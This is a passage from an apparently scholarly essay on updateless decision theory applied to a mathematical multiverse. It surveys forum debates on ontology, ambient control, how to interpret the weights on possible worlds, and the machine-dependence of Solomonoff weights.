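Dai's last example extends the theory from programs to Tegmark's Level IV multiverse. The agent would have a utility function over all mathematical structures, which Dai suggests one might write as a function on combinations of sentences in a formal set theory. The agent would then "optimize" all of mathematics, or at least those parts that depend logically on its decisions and that it can reason about. Most mathematical facts, such as seven being prime, do not depend on what *S* returns.

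Dai thought Level IV should be the default setting for a general decision theory, for two reasons. We cannot rule out that all mathematical structures exist physically. We also cannot rule out that we have preferences about mathematical structures themselves, whether or not they exist physically. Both reasons support giving the utility function a wide domain, but neither helps decide what the utilities should be. Someone who cares about only one kind of universe can still use a wide domain by giving all the others a weight of zero.

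Dai calls the expected-utility formula a temporary placeholder, because he did not want to assume that maximising expected utility is the right way to deal with uncertainty about mathematics. Two major problems also remain open. One is how to build the mathematical intuition, and the other is how to translate preferences about the physical universe faithfully into preferences about a program. At Level IV, both problems arise in their most general form. The agent has to handle logical uncertainty in every field of mathematics, and someone has to turn fuzzy human preferences into precise ones about the structures of mathematical objects.

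Faithful translation is the ontology problem again: the designers still have to determine which bits of an execution history amount to a glider.

### One translation instead of many

In 2010, Dai used the idea to explain to Roko Mijic why he expected one ontological shock where Mijic expected a series. His argument runs as follows:

1. Whatever theory of physics turns out to be correct, the structure of our universe will correspond to some mathematical structure.
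2. We can extend our preferences to cover all possible mathematical structures.
3. Our preferences will then already cover our universe, so no discovery in physics will require us to translate them again.
4. The only translation left is from fuzzy human preferences into this well-defined form, and we, or an AI, have to do it only once.

The first premise is weaker than Tegmark's mathematical universe hypothesis. It requires only that some mathematical structure match the universe in every respect the agent cares about, which is close to Hamlin's weak claim.

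The second premise can be satisfied trivially. An agent that assigns zero utility to every universe without a grid has a utility function defined everywhere, but it is the dogmatic agent that Kosoy wanted to avoid. People need an extension that agrees with what they care about, and the argument includes no method for finding one. The third step therefore guarantees that the goal will stay defined, but whether it will be the right goal depends entirely on how well someone carries out the fourth step.

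One forum user asked what would happen to a UDT agent whose models of the universe consist of quarks and leptons if these turned out to have smaller parts. Another replied that a universe of quarks and leptons and a universe of strings would both be on the agent's list of possible universes from the beginning, but added that this makes the utility function hard to specify. The designers would have to decide in advance what counts as a person in a universe of strings and in every other mathematically possible physics. De Blanc's programmer would have had to translate a goal into each ontology on a finite list, whereas Dai's designers would need one general rule that works for ontologies nobody has thought of.

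Doing the translation once still has advantages. People could do it carefully before an agent acts on it, and no later discovery by the agent could distort it. But for the same reason, the agent would keep any mistake people made in the translation.

Nesov was not convinced that one should build preferences on histories of universes, because nobody will ever know the true laws of the universe with certainty. Dai replied that if the multiverse is the execution of all possible programs, there is no uncertainty about its laws, only about which programs contain the agent. He thought decision theory already had a way to handle that uncertainty. Nesov doubted that positing such a multiverse was a meaningful way to proceed.

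### What "all mathematical structures" means

Nesov also attacked the second premise directly. He cited a 2004 paper by the philosopher Steve Awodey and argued that we cannot say what "all mathematical structures" is. Any foundation for mathematics, such as a particular set theory, covers only a portion of what people could invent, and only the process of discovery could completely define the rest. If so, a utility function on all mathematical structures has no definite domain. Dai agreed that the phrase glosses over some problems in the philosophy of mathematics, and said he was sympathetic to views like Awodey's.

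This concession matters because the argument was meant to hold for *any* physics we might discover, and it now holds only for physics that can be described in the designers' chosen set theory. Suppose they define the utility function on the structures that theory can describe. If the correct physics turns out to need mathematics from outside the theory, the agent will have an ontological crisis after all, this time because its mathematics has changed. Nothing in current physics suggests that this will happen, since physicists can state their standard theories within ordinary set theory.

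Going back to programs avoids the difficulty, because "all programs" is a definite collection once the designers have chosen a universal Turing machine. But it excludes universes that no program can compute, a gap that Kosoy's 2015 construction tries to narrow.

Nesov suggested a different way around the difficulty in another discussion, where someone complained that "all structures" had no clean definition. He answered that logic lets one reason about a whole class of structures without handling them individually. For example, anything that follows from the axioms for whole-number arithmetic holds in every structure that satisfies those axioms, including structures nobody has described. He thought this was a good enough way to work with "all mathematical structures". It removes the need to list the structures first, but it does not fully answer his own objection, because someone still has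 to choose the logic and the language. He wrote that he had hoped to stay with programs, but his investigations had led him back to the harder version of the problem.

Nesov also considered giving up on descriptions of the world. In a further exchange with Dai, he called the ontology problem a "complete show-stopper" for preferences about possible worlds and proposed looking for what he called syntactic preference, a formal object extracted from an agent's own program, from which one could compute better and better strategies for that agent. Programs and strategies are well understood, so it would at least be clear what one was working with. Dai replied that he had even fewer ideas about how to extract such a preference from an arbitrary program. Nesov had some ideas but thought them too vague to share.

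### When every consequence happens anyway

Mijic raised a different worry by asking Dai to consider a structure in which every logically possible consequence follows every action. Whenever you act, this universe creates infinitely many copies of you, which between them have every possible series of experiences. There is no fact about which copy is you. If your preferences cover all structures, you would presumably prefer some action here too. But which action you preferred would have little to do with the life you had led before, and creatures that had evolved quite different desires would not systematically prefer different actions. Mijic thought that, if Level IV is real, our own situation is very similar, except that one can argue about how much each structure should count.

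Dai answered that this exception is enough for rational decision-making. For example, suppose you are holding a glass that you want to keep intact, and you appear in two kinds of structure. In lawful ones, the glass breaks if you drop it and survives if you hold on. In perverse ones, the opposite happens. Whatever you do, the glass breaks in one kind of structure and survives in the other. If the two kinds have equal weight, you have no reason to hold on. If the lawful ones have a weight of 0.999 and the perverse ones 0.001, holding on has an expected utility of 0.999 and dropping the glass has 0.001.

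On this view, Mijic's own structure does not affect the choice between actions. Every consequence follows every action there, so the structure adds the same amount to the expected utility of each option. The choice depends only on structures in which actions make a difference. Mijic accepted that one can do the calculation, but he thought it was a game of make-believe, because the agent has to invent for itself how real each part of "everything" is.

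Philosophers had argued about a similar problem since the 1970s. David Lewis defended modal realism, the view that every way a world could be is the way some world is. He held that these other worlds are as concrete as ours, but that nothing in one can cause anything in another. In 1974, Robert Adams asked what would be wrong with bringing about an evil if the same evil will occur in some other world anyway. If all possible worlds exist, so do all possible goods and evils, and the total seems fixed regardless of what anyone does.

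Lewis replied that this is a problem only for an especially pure utilitarian, who wants to maximise the total good no matter where it occurs or who enjoys it. Most people's moral concerns are more egocentric. An essay in ePhilosopher explains the reply by saying that wanting not to cause evil yourself is not idle, even though wanting other worlds to be different is. Cresswell discusses a version of the objection about self-interest, in which your counterpart in another world gets what you want if you do not. He thinks Lewis is right to answer that we care about ourselves.

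This reply does little to help an updateless agent that adds up utility over every program on its list. The agent cannot decide to care only about its own world, because it fixes its weights before it has any evidence about which world that is. It resembles the pure utilitarian, for whom Lewis admitted the problem is real.

### Utility as a constant

The problem is easier to state exactly for programs. If a program has only one possible result and contains the agent's code, how can the agent's choice affect that result? In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov (2010) answers this using Newcomb's problem, in which an agent may take one or both of two boxes. The first box contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to leave the first box, and nothing otherwise.

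Nesov writes Newcomb's problem as a program that runs both the agent's code and the predictor's, which are written differently but always return the same answer. An agent that treats only its own code as open to choice holds the predictor's answer constant. Taking both boxes then always looks $1,000 better, so the agent takes both and gets $1,000. An agent that has proved that the two routines return the same answer compares $1,000,000 for taking one box with $1,000 for taking both, so it leaves the $1,000 box.

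So the agent has to work out for itself how the result depends on its choice, using the definitions of itself and of the world. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a later survey of the difficulties of reasoning from inside one's environment, counts among them that such an agent has to optimise something that is not of the type "function", because nothing in the world is marked as the input for the agent's action.

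To find the dependence, Nesov's agent searches for proofs of statements such as "if the agent returns 1, the world program returns 1,000,000", which Nesov calls moral arguments. When its time runs out, it takes the action for which it has proved the best result. The method comes from Vladimir Slepnev, another forum contributor, who had shown that it can solve a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Nesov calls this kind of influence ambient control, because the agent may affect the world wherever something depends logically on its decision.

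The method has a weak point because, in logic, anything follows from a false statement. If the agent will leave the first box, then "if it takes both boxes, it gets $5 million" is true, because the "if" part is false. An agent that proved this statement would take both boxes. To prove it this way, however, the agent would first have to prove that it will *not* take both boxes, which it normally cannot do before it has decided. Nesov described a further safeguard in a comment. The agent immediately takes any action that it proves it will not take, so an agent whose reasoning is consistent will never find such a proof.

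In *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control*, Nesov drops the requirement that the world be a program. The agent reasons in a mathematical theory, such as standard set theory, to which its designers add two symbols, *A* and *U*. Axioms that describe the agent's code define *A*, the action the agent actually takes. A separate set of axioms defines *U*, the actual utility. Each symbol has one value, for example *A* = 2 and *U* = 1,000.

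Nesov calls the definition of *U* the agent's preference. The number itself would be no help to the agent in choosing, and proving it too early would open the way to absurd moral arguments. The definition is useful because the agent can combine it with the definition of *A* to prove statements of the form

$$A = x \;\Rightarrow\; U = y$$

for different actions *x*. Together these statements make up a function from actions to utilities. Decision theorists usually take such a function as given, but here the agent discovers it by reasoning.

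Since axioms can describe things that no program computes, the outcome can be a real number, an infinite set or any other mathematical structure. Nesov concludes that nothing is exempt from ambient control in principle. In practice, many definitions will be constant with respect to a given agent, meaning that the agent finds only one possible value for each of them, whatever it does.

A critic objected that this stretches the word "control". Whether you have an odd or even number of eyes open is an abstract function of you, but the critic would not say you control it unless, for instance, a light came on when the number was odd. Nesov replied that the concept's purpose is to present the consequences of possible decisions so that the agent can evaluate them. If an agent can value abstract things, the concept has to cover them too.

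Another commenter pointed out that many programs can compute the same result, and that an agent with limited time may prove different things about them. Two agents could therefore behave differently even if their definitions of utility are mathematically equivalent. Nesov accepted this and said that the constant's value does not matter at all, only how one defines it. This makes the axioms hard to write. The axioms for a glider maximiser would have to include a definition of a glider that works in every structure, and ambient control does not help with writing that definition.

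### Whether the total is still fixed

Ambient control answers part of Adams's complaint. In the two-program example, the total is 0.67 if *S* returns *a* and 0.60 if it returns *b*. *S* compares the two outputs and returns *a*, and that is why the total is 0.67. The decision therefore isn't pointless, even though the total was never going to be anything else. A different decision would have gone with a different total, in the only sense of "would have" available to an agent in a deterministic world.

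Adams could reply that if everything possible exists, there is much more on the list than programs that run *S*. There are also programs with the same surroundings in which a fixed instruction takes the place of *S* and always returns *a*, or always returns *b*. Suppose that utility depends only on what happens outside the agent, and that it is 1 after *a* and 0 after *b*:

| Program | Weight | Utility if *S* returns *a* | Utility if *S* returns *b* |
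|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns *a* | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Always returns *b* | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs *S* | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Total if each distinct course of events counts once | | 1 | 1 |

The weighted total depends on *S*, but the total in the last row does not, because both courses of events occur whatever *S* returns, and the program that runs *S* only repeats one of them. Adams's complaint is about a total like the one in the last row, taken over all possibilities. With such a total, knowing that *U* depends logically on *A* doesn't help the agent, because it would prove the same value of *U* for every action.

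So the answer works for Dai's programs only because a program that runs *S* adds its own weight to whatever course of events it produces. It does not automatically carry over to Level IV, because Tegmark counts isomorphic structures as one, so two programs that describe the same universe would describe a single member of his multiverse. The agent's decision can change the total only if that universe counts for more when more programs produce it.

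The Solomonoff measure does count in this way, because it adds up the shares of all the programs that produce an output. When *S* returns *a* and not *b*, the programs that run *S* give their shares to different outputs, and in that sense the agent controls part of the measure. *Ambient control of the arithmetical hierarchy*, a later forum post, applies the same idea to Chaitin's constant, the probability that a universal Turing machine halts when its program consists of random bits. The constant's digits encode whether each program halts, including the agent's own, so the agent's decisions help to determine the digits. On this view, how much an agent can change depends on the weight of the programs that run it.

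## How much each mathematical structure counts (2009–2025)

An agent with preferences about an endless list of universes cannot simply add up their utilities. Suppose action *a* gives a utility of 1 in odd-numbered universes and 0 in even-numbered ones, and the reverse is true of action *b*. Both totals are infinite, so the agent has no reason to prefer either action. If universe *n* has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, however, the totals are 2/3 for *a* and 1/3 for *b*.

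The agent now has an answer, but it depends on how the universes are numbered. If someone swaps universe 1 with universe 2, universe 3 with universe 4, and so on, the agent chooses *b* instead. Equal weights would avoid this, but they are impossible on an infinite list, because they add up to infinity if each weight is positive, however small, and to zero if each is zero. Some universes therefore have to count for more than others, and the agent's choices may depend on which ones.

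### Belief, reality or care

Dai had described the weights in his decision theory as a probability distribution. Later in 2009, in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, he asked what such weights mean, and listed four answers that he had considered or held at some point:

| What is real | What a world's weight means | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| One possible world | How strongly the agent believes that this world is the real one | It seems arbitrary which world is real. Most possible worlds are lifeless, so we would be very lucky to be alive. We know nothing about the process that selects the real world. |
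| All possible worlds | How strongly the agent believes that it is in this world | Before observing anything, the agent has no reason to think it is in one world rather than another, but the weights can't all be equal. |
| All possible worlds, to different degrees | How real this world is | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real, and we know nothing about the process that determines this. |
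| All possible worlds | How much the agent cares about this world | It seems arbitrary which worlds the agent cares about, though perhaps values are allowed to be arbitrary. |

Reading weights as care fits the formula for expected utility, odd as it sounds, because the formula multiplies each utility by a weight whether that weight expresses belief or care. On the care reading, giving a coin a probability of one half of landing heads means that you care equally about a dollar in the heads worlds and a dollar in the tails worlds.

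Another forum participant proposed a test for care that does not mention existence. You care about a hypothetical situation if you would pay a penny now, unconditionally, to stop your loved ones from dying in it. You would pay to save them if some faraway digit of pi is even, and also if it is odd, although one of these cases is mathematically impossible. The participant thought this made care a more natural input for a decision theory than existence. Someone who reads weights as beliefs can reply that you pay for both only because you don't know which case is impossible, so the example is compatible with reading weights as either beliefs or care.

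Dai leaned towards treating the weights as degrees of care, because every answer involves arbitrariness and it is easiest to accept in what an agent cares about. Weights that an agent has before it observes anything should express total ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains information. For example, if the weights come from feeding random bits to a universal Turing machine, anyone who looks at them can infer which machine was used. Dai asked where that information came from. Saying that evolution built it into our genes doesn't settle the question, because evolution can be trusted here only so far as it resembles learning from evidence, and then it must have had its own starting weights. The care reading also suits an updateless agent, which still counts worlds that its observations rule out.

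Dai saw the cost of this answer. It adds one more hard problem to the pile called "values", where it may never be solved.

### Can a theist choose the weights?

A commenter on Dai's post thought that, under the care reading, only taste separates a creationist from a rational atheist. Some possible worlds contain a god, and the commenter found those worlds more pleasant. If no set of weights is more correct than another, why not give all the weight to worlds where everything turns out well?

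Another participant answered that choosing the initial weights belongs to moral philosophy, as choosing a utility function does. Once an agent has its weights, its preferences determine which decisions are right, and wishing does not change them. The participant also proposed a test. If someone gave you a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real, would you put all your money into lottery tickets? If you would behave much as before, you already care more about simple worlds, in which nearly all tickets lose.

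The commenter conceded that this was a good point, but still wanted a reason to favour simple worlds. There are also infinitely many worlds in which success depends on how much of your skin you cover in red paint. The commenter's old reason was that favouring simplicity works, but this assumes that one world is real and that it is simple.

Mijic raised a similar objection in the 2010 exchange in which he called the weights a game of make-believe. He argued that if reality depends on weights people choose, then a theist who gives a high weight only to universes with a god is correct to pray, and the power of technology is merely a shared delusion. He admitted that his dislike of this conclusion did not make it false.

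Nesov answered that people do not choose their weights. The weights belong to the program that a mind runs, and a mind can no more change its program at will than it can change the laws of physics. Prayer would be correct only for a mind that had the theist's weights, and Nesov did not expect any human to have them. He thought religious people have a loose network of beliefs about God that would not survive reflection, whereas a mind with the theist's weights would act as if God were real no matter what it observed, and nobody could deconvert it.

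Mijic objected that an atheist should then regret not having been thoroughly indoctrinated into a religion, since that would have made it correct to expect heaven. He thought any theory of rationality that leaves people regretting their own rationality deserves serious scepticism. Nesov saw this regret as no different from wishing that God existed, since both are wishes for equally impossible things.

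Nesov's answer explains why an ordinary theist can be wrong, but it implies that a mind with strange enough weights would make no mistake. This is hard to accept if weights are beliefs about what is real, but easier if they are values, since we already accept that a mind could reason perfectly and still want something bizarre. In reply to Mijic, Dai likewise suggested treating the weights as measures of how much we care, agreeing that it was ugly to treat them as a pretence about how real things are. But he had not completely given up on an objective measure of reality or importance. He wrote that some parts of mathematics seem easier to reach than others, in a way that does not depend on how human minds work.

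### Caring without existence

In 2014, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant defended a more radical version of the care reading in a dialogue between two people, A and B. He believed in a multiverse at least as large as Tegmark's Level IV, but denied that any part of it exists more, or is more likely, than any other.

A tells B about a civilisation that has evolved in a simulated Game of Life and is trying to stop someone from building a doomsday device. B hopes that it survives. B's hope does not change when A says that nobody will ever learn the outcome, or later that the researchers have cancelled the project and stopped the simulation. It concerns what the rules lead to, whether or not anyone runs them. It weakens only when A says that the rules are really much more complicated than the Game of Life and take millions of bits to describe. B then still hopes the civilisation survives, but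 "not nearly as much".

B cares more about simpler universes. A objects that without a concept of existence, B cannot use Solomonoff induction, which predicts by giving simpler worlds a higher probability. B replies that this makes no difference to decisions. Someone who thinks a universe has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰ multiplies its utility by 2⁻¹⁰, and so does someone who thinks probability is meaningless here but cares about that universe with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰. Both therefore choose the same action.

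A suspects that something is still missing, because B has no reason to *expect* simple observations. B answers that actions matter more in the cases where simple things happen, so B prepares for those cases, and asks how this differs from expecting them. When A asks why we find ourselves in such a simple world if no world is more likely than another, B rejects the question because calling our situation unlikely already requires a measure over worlds.

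Ordinary talk about existence still makes sense on this view. One commenter asked what it would mean to say that Paris exists but Minas Tirith, a city in Tolkien's novels, does not. Garrabrant replied that it means Paris is within the visible universe, which is a useful fact relative to an observer. He rejected only a global sense of existence that applies to whole universes.

Another commenter asked why Garrabrant didn't walk into a casino and care really hard about winning. He has no reason to, because he would have to judge any change in what he cares about by his current weights. Suppose he is about to bet on one of the 37 numbers on a roulette wheel, and the worlds in which it comes up have 1/37 of his care. If he changed himself to care only about those worlds, the bet would look excellent afterwards. But it would still lose money in worlds that have 36/37 of his care now.

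Abram Demski, another researcher in decision theory, said that the view would change his own decisions, because he would care about different things if he discovered that existence was meaningless. Garrabrant's claim of identical decisions is true only for people whose care already follows the Solomonoff weights. Daniel Kokotajlo similarly pointed out that for any wacky set of beliefs about the world, one can find values that lead to normal behaviour. The match with Solomonoff induction therefore shows only that Garrabrant's view is consistent with acting normally, and is not evidence that the view is correct.

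### Where would such care come from?

Slepnev asked whether evolution had given us this concern for all possible worlds, weighted by their simplicity, and if so, when. He asked whether monkeys, fish or bacteria had it. It could not be a law of nature that all minds have it, because one can build an updateless agent with any weights.

Garrabrant answered that evolution produces minds that think in terms of simplicity in the worlds where doing so works, and that even bacteria depend on chemistry staying the same. Slepnev replied that bacteria are adapted to their own environment, not to a mixture of all possible ones. Evolution resembles a learner that may have started with simplicity weights but has since seen much evidence. There is no reason for it to produce minds that start over, since minds that use the evidence would be more efficient.

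Garrabrant then suggested that he could care only about universes that contain him, because his actions do not change the others. Slepnev pointed out that the dialogue was about universes that do not contain him. Garrabrant said that preferences about those universes play no part in his decisions and so carry no evolutionary disadvantage. That explains how such preferences could survive, but not why anyone would have them in the first place.

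Other critics thought the preference was wrong, whatever its origin. One agreed that people like simple laws, which are easier to remember and reason about, but thought this had nothing to do with how much the inhabitants matter. This critic argued that monkeys running on a complicated cellular automaton would not care about its rules, and that it makes little sense to care less about people because they "run on uglier physics". Kokotajlo thought people in complicated worlds might be less beautiful in some abstract way but not less valuable morally, and that he should help them if he could.

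A universe that takes 20 more bits to describe than another gets about a millionth of the weight. Garrabrant replied that this does not mean one person's happiness is a million times as important as another's, and that intuitions about finite numbers do not carry over easily to an infinite multiverse. Kokotajlo thought this kind of argument was dubious in general, and compared it to expecting to win the lottery because infinitely many copies of you will win in an infinite world.

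### Equal care for every tape

Dai offered a way to reach almost the same weights without caring less about anyone. Suppose you want to avoid "physics racism" and care about everyone equally. You can influence only things that change, which are roughly computations, and there are infinitely many of those. The obvious solution is to spread your care evenly over the possible input tapes of a universal Turing machine. You give half to tapes that begin with 0 and half to tapes that begin with 1, then halve each share again according to the next bit, and so on.

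Simple universes get more weight because, as in the Solomonoff measure, shorter programs appear on a larger share of the tapes. Each inhabitant counts equally on each tape, but the inhabitants of a universe with a 10-bit program appear on about a million times as many tapes as those of a universe with a 30-bit program. Dai thought some people might find this easier to accept than the idea that some universes are more real or that some people deserve more care.

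Garrabrant agreed with the result and said his own weights came from a similar intuition about caring for everyone equally. But he would not say that there are "more copies" of some people, because he thought the only measure was the one he assigned. When Dai asked what he based that measure on, Garrabrant admitted that his answer was not satisfying, though he thought it was as good as any answer to where one's utility function comes from. Dai said he still wasn't sure the care reading was right.

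The derivation gives every tape equal weight, so two tapes that produce identical histories count twice, whereas Tegmark would count one structure. Another commenter tried to derive weights that favor simplicity while counting each universe only once. For any simple set of laws, there are many longer sets that add an exception nobody is likely to notice. For instance, two photons that meet at a certain place at 5:03:05 pm on 7 March 3243 might produce three photons. At any given length of description, simpler basic laws leave more room for such exceptions. Most observers would therefore see simple laws, even if every universe had the same weight.

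A critic replied that exceptions can just as well be conspicuous, such as a regular array of giant black holes, and that nobody had shown hidden exceptions to be more common. The argument also relies on counting, which is unreliable for infinite collections. For example, each even number *n* can be matched with ten odd numbers, those from 10*n* + 1 to 10*n* + 19, without using any odd number twice, even though odd numbers are not ten times as common as even ones.

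Brian Tomasik pointed out a strange consequence of simplicity weights. Suppose there are several simulations of you making a decision, one of neurons, one of molecules and one of quantum physics. The neuron simulation is the simplest, so it has by far the greatest weight. Even if you are in the quantum simulation, your choice will usually match the one made in the neuron simulation, so you should choose mainly based on what happens in the neuron simulation. Garrabrant found this plausible, but thought nobody yet understood the subject well enough to sacrifice our own world for others on these grounds.

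### The choice of machine

Kokotajlo noticed that Dai's equal care for tapes still depends on the programming language. Markus Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010) shows how much this can matter. On a universal machine that most people would consider natural, a string of a million random bits almost certainly has no short program, so its weight is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. A second machine could print that string if its input is 0. If its input begins with 1, it would ignore the 1 and run the rest on the first machine. The second machine is also universal, because it can run any of the first machine's programs by adding one extra bit. On this machine, the string has a weight of more than one half.

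If the string encodes the history of a universe, an agent that uses the second machine gives that universe more than half of its total care. It gives every other universe half the weight that an agent using the first machine would, so the two agents agree on the relative weights of all the others. Caring equally about all tapes doesn't determine which agent is right, because half of all tapes begin with 0 whichever machine reads them.

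The second machine looks rigged, and Müller tried to formalize this impression. He observed that the second machine can easily imitate the first by putting a 1 in front of the input, while the first needs the million-bit string to imitate the second. Perhaps unnatural machines are always hard to imitate. If so, one could weight the machines themselves and average over them.

To find such weights, Müller considered a random walk among universal machines. At each step, the current machine reads a random bit, and the way it treats the rest of its input makes it equivalent to another machine, to which the walk moves. When only one of the two possible bits leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that one. If the walk settled into a pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine would be that machine's natural weight μ. These weights would satisfy

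$$\mu(U) = \sum_V \mu(V)\, P_V(U)$$

where *P_V(U)* is the probability of moving from machine *V* to machine *U*.

Müller proved that no such weights exist for the set of all universal machines. He constructed an endless series of machines, each turning into the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1. A walk that enters the series may never leave it, so the walk does not settle into a pattern. He compared the series to a computer virus because each machine mostly imitates slightly modified copies of itself.

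Some smaller collections of machines do have stable weights, but using one replaces the choice of a machine with the choice of a collection. If a collection works, relabeling all its machines' outputs by a reversible rule produces a collection that works just as well and, for many such rules, differs from the original. Müller compared this to describing a box of gas, where one can list the particles' positions before their velocities or the other way round. A description of a universe involves the same choice of encoding. He concluded that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail, although his proofs cover only his own method.

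At a later workshop on logical uncertainty, participants noticed that Müller's walk penalised machines that are hard to imitate but not machines that are bad at imitating others. Some natural changes to the rules removed the problem caused by his endless series. But two participants then proved more generally that a broad class of rules for moving between these machines also has no stable weights.

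### The product and the ceiling

When Dai asked Kosoy in 2015 which machine generates the multiverse, she replied that the question is easier to answer if only the product of weight and utility has meaning. A change of machine is then equivalent to a change of utility function. If *w* and *w′* are the weights from two machines, then for every universe *x*,

$$w(x)\,u(x) = w'(x)\left[\frac{w(x)}{w'(x)}\,u(x)\right]$$

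An agent can therefore switch from *w* to *w′* and replace its utility function with the one in brackets without changing any decision. For example, two universes with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and utilities of 1 and 3 contribute 0.8 and 0.6 to the total. They contribute the same amounts if their weights are both 0.5 and their utilities are 1.6 and 1.2. To switch to Müller's rigged machine, an agent would roughly double the utility of every universe except the million-bit one, and divide that universe's utility by about 2⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹.

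On this view, "people in complicated universes matter equally but are less real" and "people in complicated universes are equally real but matter less" describe the same agent. Garrabrant and his critics then disagree about how to divide the product into two factors. But an agent's designers still have to get the product right. If they choose a machine and a utility function separately, as if the machine were a neutral technical detail, they could give the agent goals that nobody intended.

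Kosoy added that the freedom to move factors around has limits. The Solomonoff weights determine how the product behaves as universes get more complex, and a computable utility function cannot fully cancel the higher weight they give to short descriptions. A commenter on Garrabrant's post had suggested a different limit. An agent does not know exactly what its own decision algorithm is, and because this uncertainty is closely tied to its uncertainty about which universe it is in, the commenter concluded that care cannot replace either one. Garrabrant did not see why a theory would need to include uncertainty about one's own algorithm.

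Dai proposed a weaker role for the Solomonoff measure, as only a limit on how much a being of finite complexity *can* care about each universe. In an earlier comment, he had made a similar proposal in which each mathematical structure has a measure that represents its "fraction of all math", and the agent's utility for the structure ranges from zero, for a total dystopia, to its full measure, for a total utopia. Since the measures have a finite total, so do the utilities. Dai compared the result to average utilitarianism, which aims to maximise average welfare, except that each person counts according to their measure. He admitted that it had counterintuitive implications of its own. By 2015, he knew of no strong argument for caring exactly according to the Solomonoff measure, and it seemed plausible to him only because there were no good alternatives.

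A standard result in algorithmic information theory supports the idea of a ceiling. If a program can compute an agent's weights *w*, and *m* is the Solomonoff measure, then for every universe *x*

$$w(x) \le c\, m(x)$$

where the constant *c* can be large only if the shortest program for *w* is long. To devote half of its care to one random million-bit universe, a mind would therefore need to contain about a million bits of information about that universe. A smaller mind cannot single it out.

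The ceiling is loose, however. If the shortest program for an agent's weights is 1,000 bits long, *c* can be as large as about 2¹⁰⁰⁰. There is also no minimum weight, so an agent may care equally about a simple universe and one that takes 20 more bits to describe, as long as it cares less about the simple one than the ceiling allows. The ceiling therefore rules out some extreme weightings for small minds, but Kokotajlo can still give people on complicated physics as much weight as people on simple physics in any finite set of universes, if he gives all of them little enough weight.

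### Whether to care about a multiverse at all

In 2025, Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in algorithmic information theory, questioned whether agents should have such preferences. He objected to updateless decision theory because he thought it would magnify any error in the agent's starting weights. An updateless agent might follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics, whereas an ordinary agent can learn from its mistakes.

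Wyeth had three objections to extending such a theory to a mathematical multiverse:

- He saw no direct reason to believe that the multiverse is real. Agents reason about many possible computations in order to succeed in the actual universe, and it may be a mistake to project this way of thinking onto the world.
- Even if the multiverse is real, he doubted that any practical agent could reason about it or form preferences over it.
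- If some agents did, agents that care only about our universe should outcompete them locally.

He considered the first objection the most important. Counterfactual mugging illustrates the competition argument. After seeing heads, an updateless agent pays the $100 for the sake of the case where the coin landed tails. An agent that cares only about the world it sees keeps the money. If such cases are common, agents with local concerns will end up with more resources. But this is a prediction about which agents will have power, and it does not show that people ought to share their preferences.

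Dai replied that we have to give some credence to the possibility that we should care about the whole multiverse, and so need to work out how to do that. His reasons were that we cannot confidently rule out that the multiverse is real, or that we can care about it, and that we are very uncertain about what we should value. He suggested that a method for handling moral uncertainty could weigh the results against other views.

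He also argued that a complete multiverse may be simpler than any one universe in it. A short program can run every possible program by dovetailing. It runs the first program for one step, then the first two for one more step each, then the first three, and so on, so that no program has to wait for another to finish. A program for one particular universe might be much longer. Wyeth answered that this doesn't shorten an explanation of what we observe, because the explanation must also specify where we are in the multiverse. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe our universe directly, it may take about as many to pick it out from everything the short program runs.

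Wyeth expected that a superintelligence would be able to rule out the multiverse. Dai asked how it could rule out that our universe is a program that runs every other program, or a bank of machines that tries every possible input. He thought such hypotheses would always have a non-negligible combined weight, so any agent would have to take them into account. He also asked why, if there is only one universe, it happens to be suitable for intelligent life. Wyeth doubted that physicists know enough about universes with different constants to say how special ours is.

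Wyeth put the probability that we live in such a universe, or in an infinite mathematical multiverse that favours simplicity, at about 33%. He pointed out that we have no correct computable theory of everything, so we do not know whether a computer could simulate our universe. Dai replied that nothing we observe looks uncomputable. Wyeth answered that some uncomputable processes might look to us like random coin flips. But he accepted that an infinite collection can be simpler than its members, and that if our universe is a typical member of some collection, we should take seriously the possibility that the whole collection exists. He wrote that the discussion had started to shift his intuitions slightly towards Dai's.

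## A utility function on binary sequences (2015)

Dai proposed Level IV as a domain for utility functions but gave no example of one. Kosoy gave one in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, posted in February 2015 under the name Squark. She started with the glider maximiser, whose goal makes sense only inside a Game of Life, and extended that goal to assign a value to every universe she considered.

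### Universes as sequences of bits

Kosoy thought it was "not even remotely clear" how to define the collection of all mathematical structures. She replaced that collection with the set of all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, which is easy to define, and claimed that the two are conceptually very close. A sequence describes a universe in roughly the way a digital file describes a film. For example, you can encode a Game of Life by going through the cells in a fixed order and writing 1 for live and 0 for dead.

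Some mathematical structures involve too many facts to list in a binary sequence, even an infinite one. Kosoy argued that an agent can safely ignore these structures because whatever it perceives in a finite time fits into finitely many bits. The agent therefore never has to assume that a larger reality exists at the fundamental level, though it may still use one as a model to explain what it observes. A commenter objected that Level IV is supposed to be the most general multiverse conceivable, and that one can conceive of observers who take in infinitely much information.

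A simpler objection is that Kosoy's argument is about what an agent can perceive, but an agent can also care about things it can't perceive. One of Dai's reasons for choosing Level IV was that we may care about mathematical structures for their own sake, and the limits of our senses don't rule that out.

The domain also gives some kinds of physics more weight than others. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, a list of puzzles that Dai posted in 2012, asked how many bits a Turing machine needs to predict Maxwell's equations, which describe continuous fields. A program for such a world has to build up continuous mathematics before it can encode any physics, while a program for a grid of cells can encode its physics directly. If the added mathematics takes 300 bits, it divides the weight of every world of fields by 2³⁰⁰.

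Kosoy takes her weights from the Solomonoff measure, written μ. If *X* is the set of all infinite binary sequences, the expected utility is

$$E(U) = \int_X U(x)\, d\mu(x)$$

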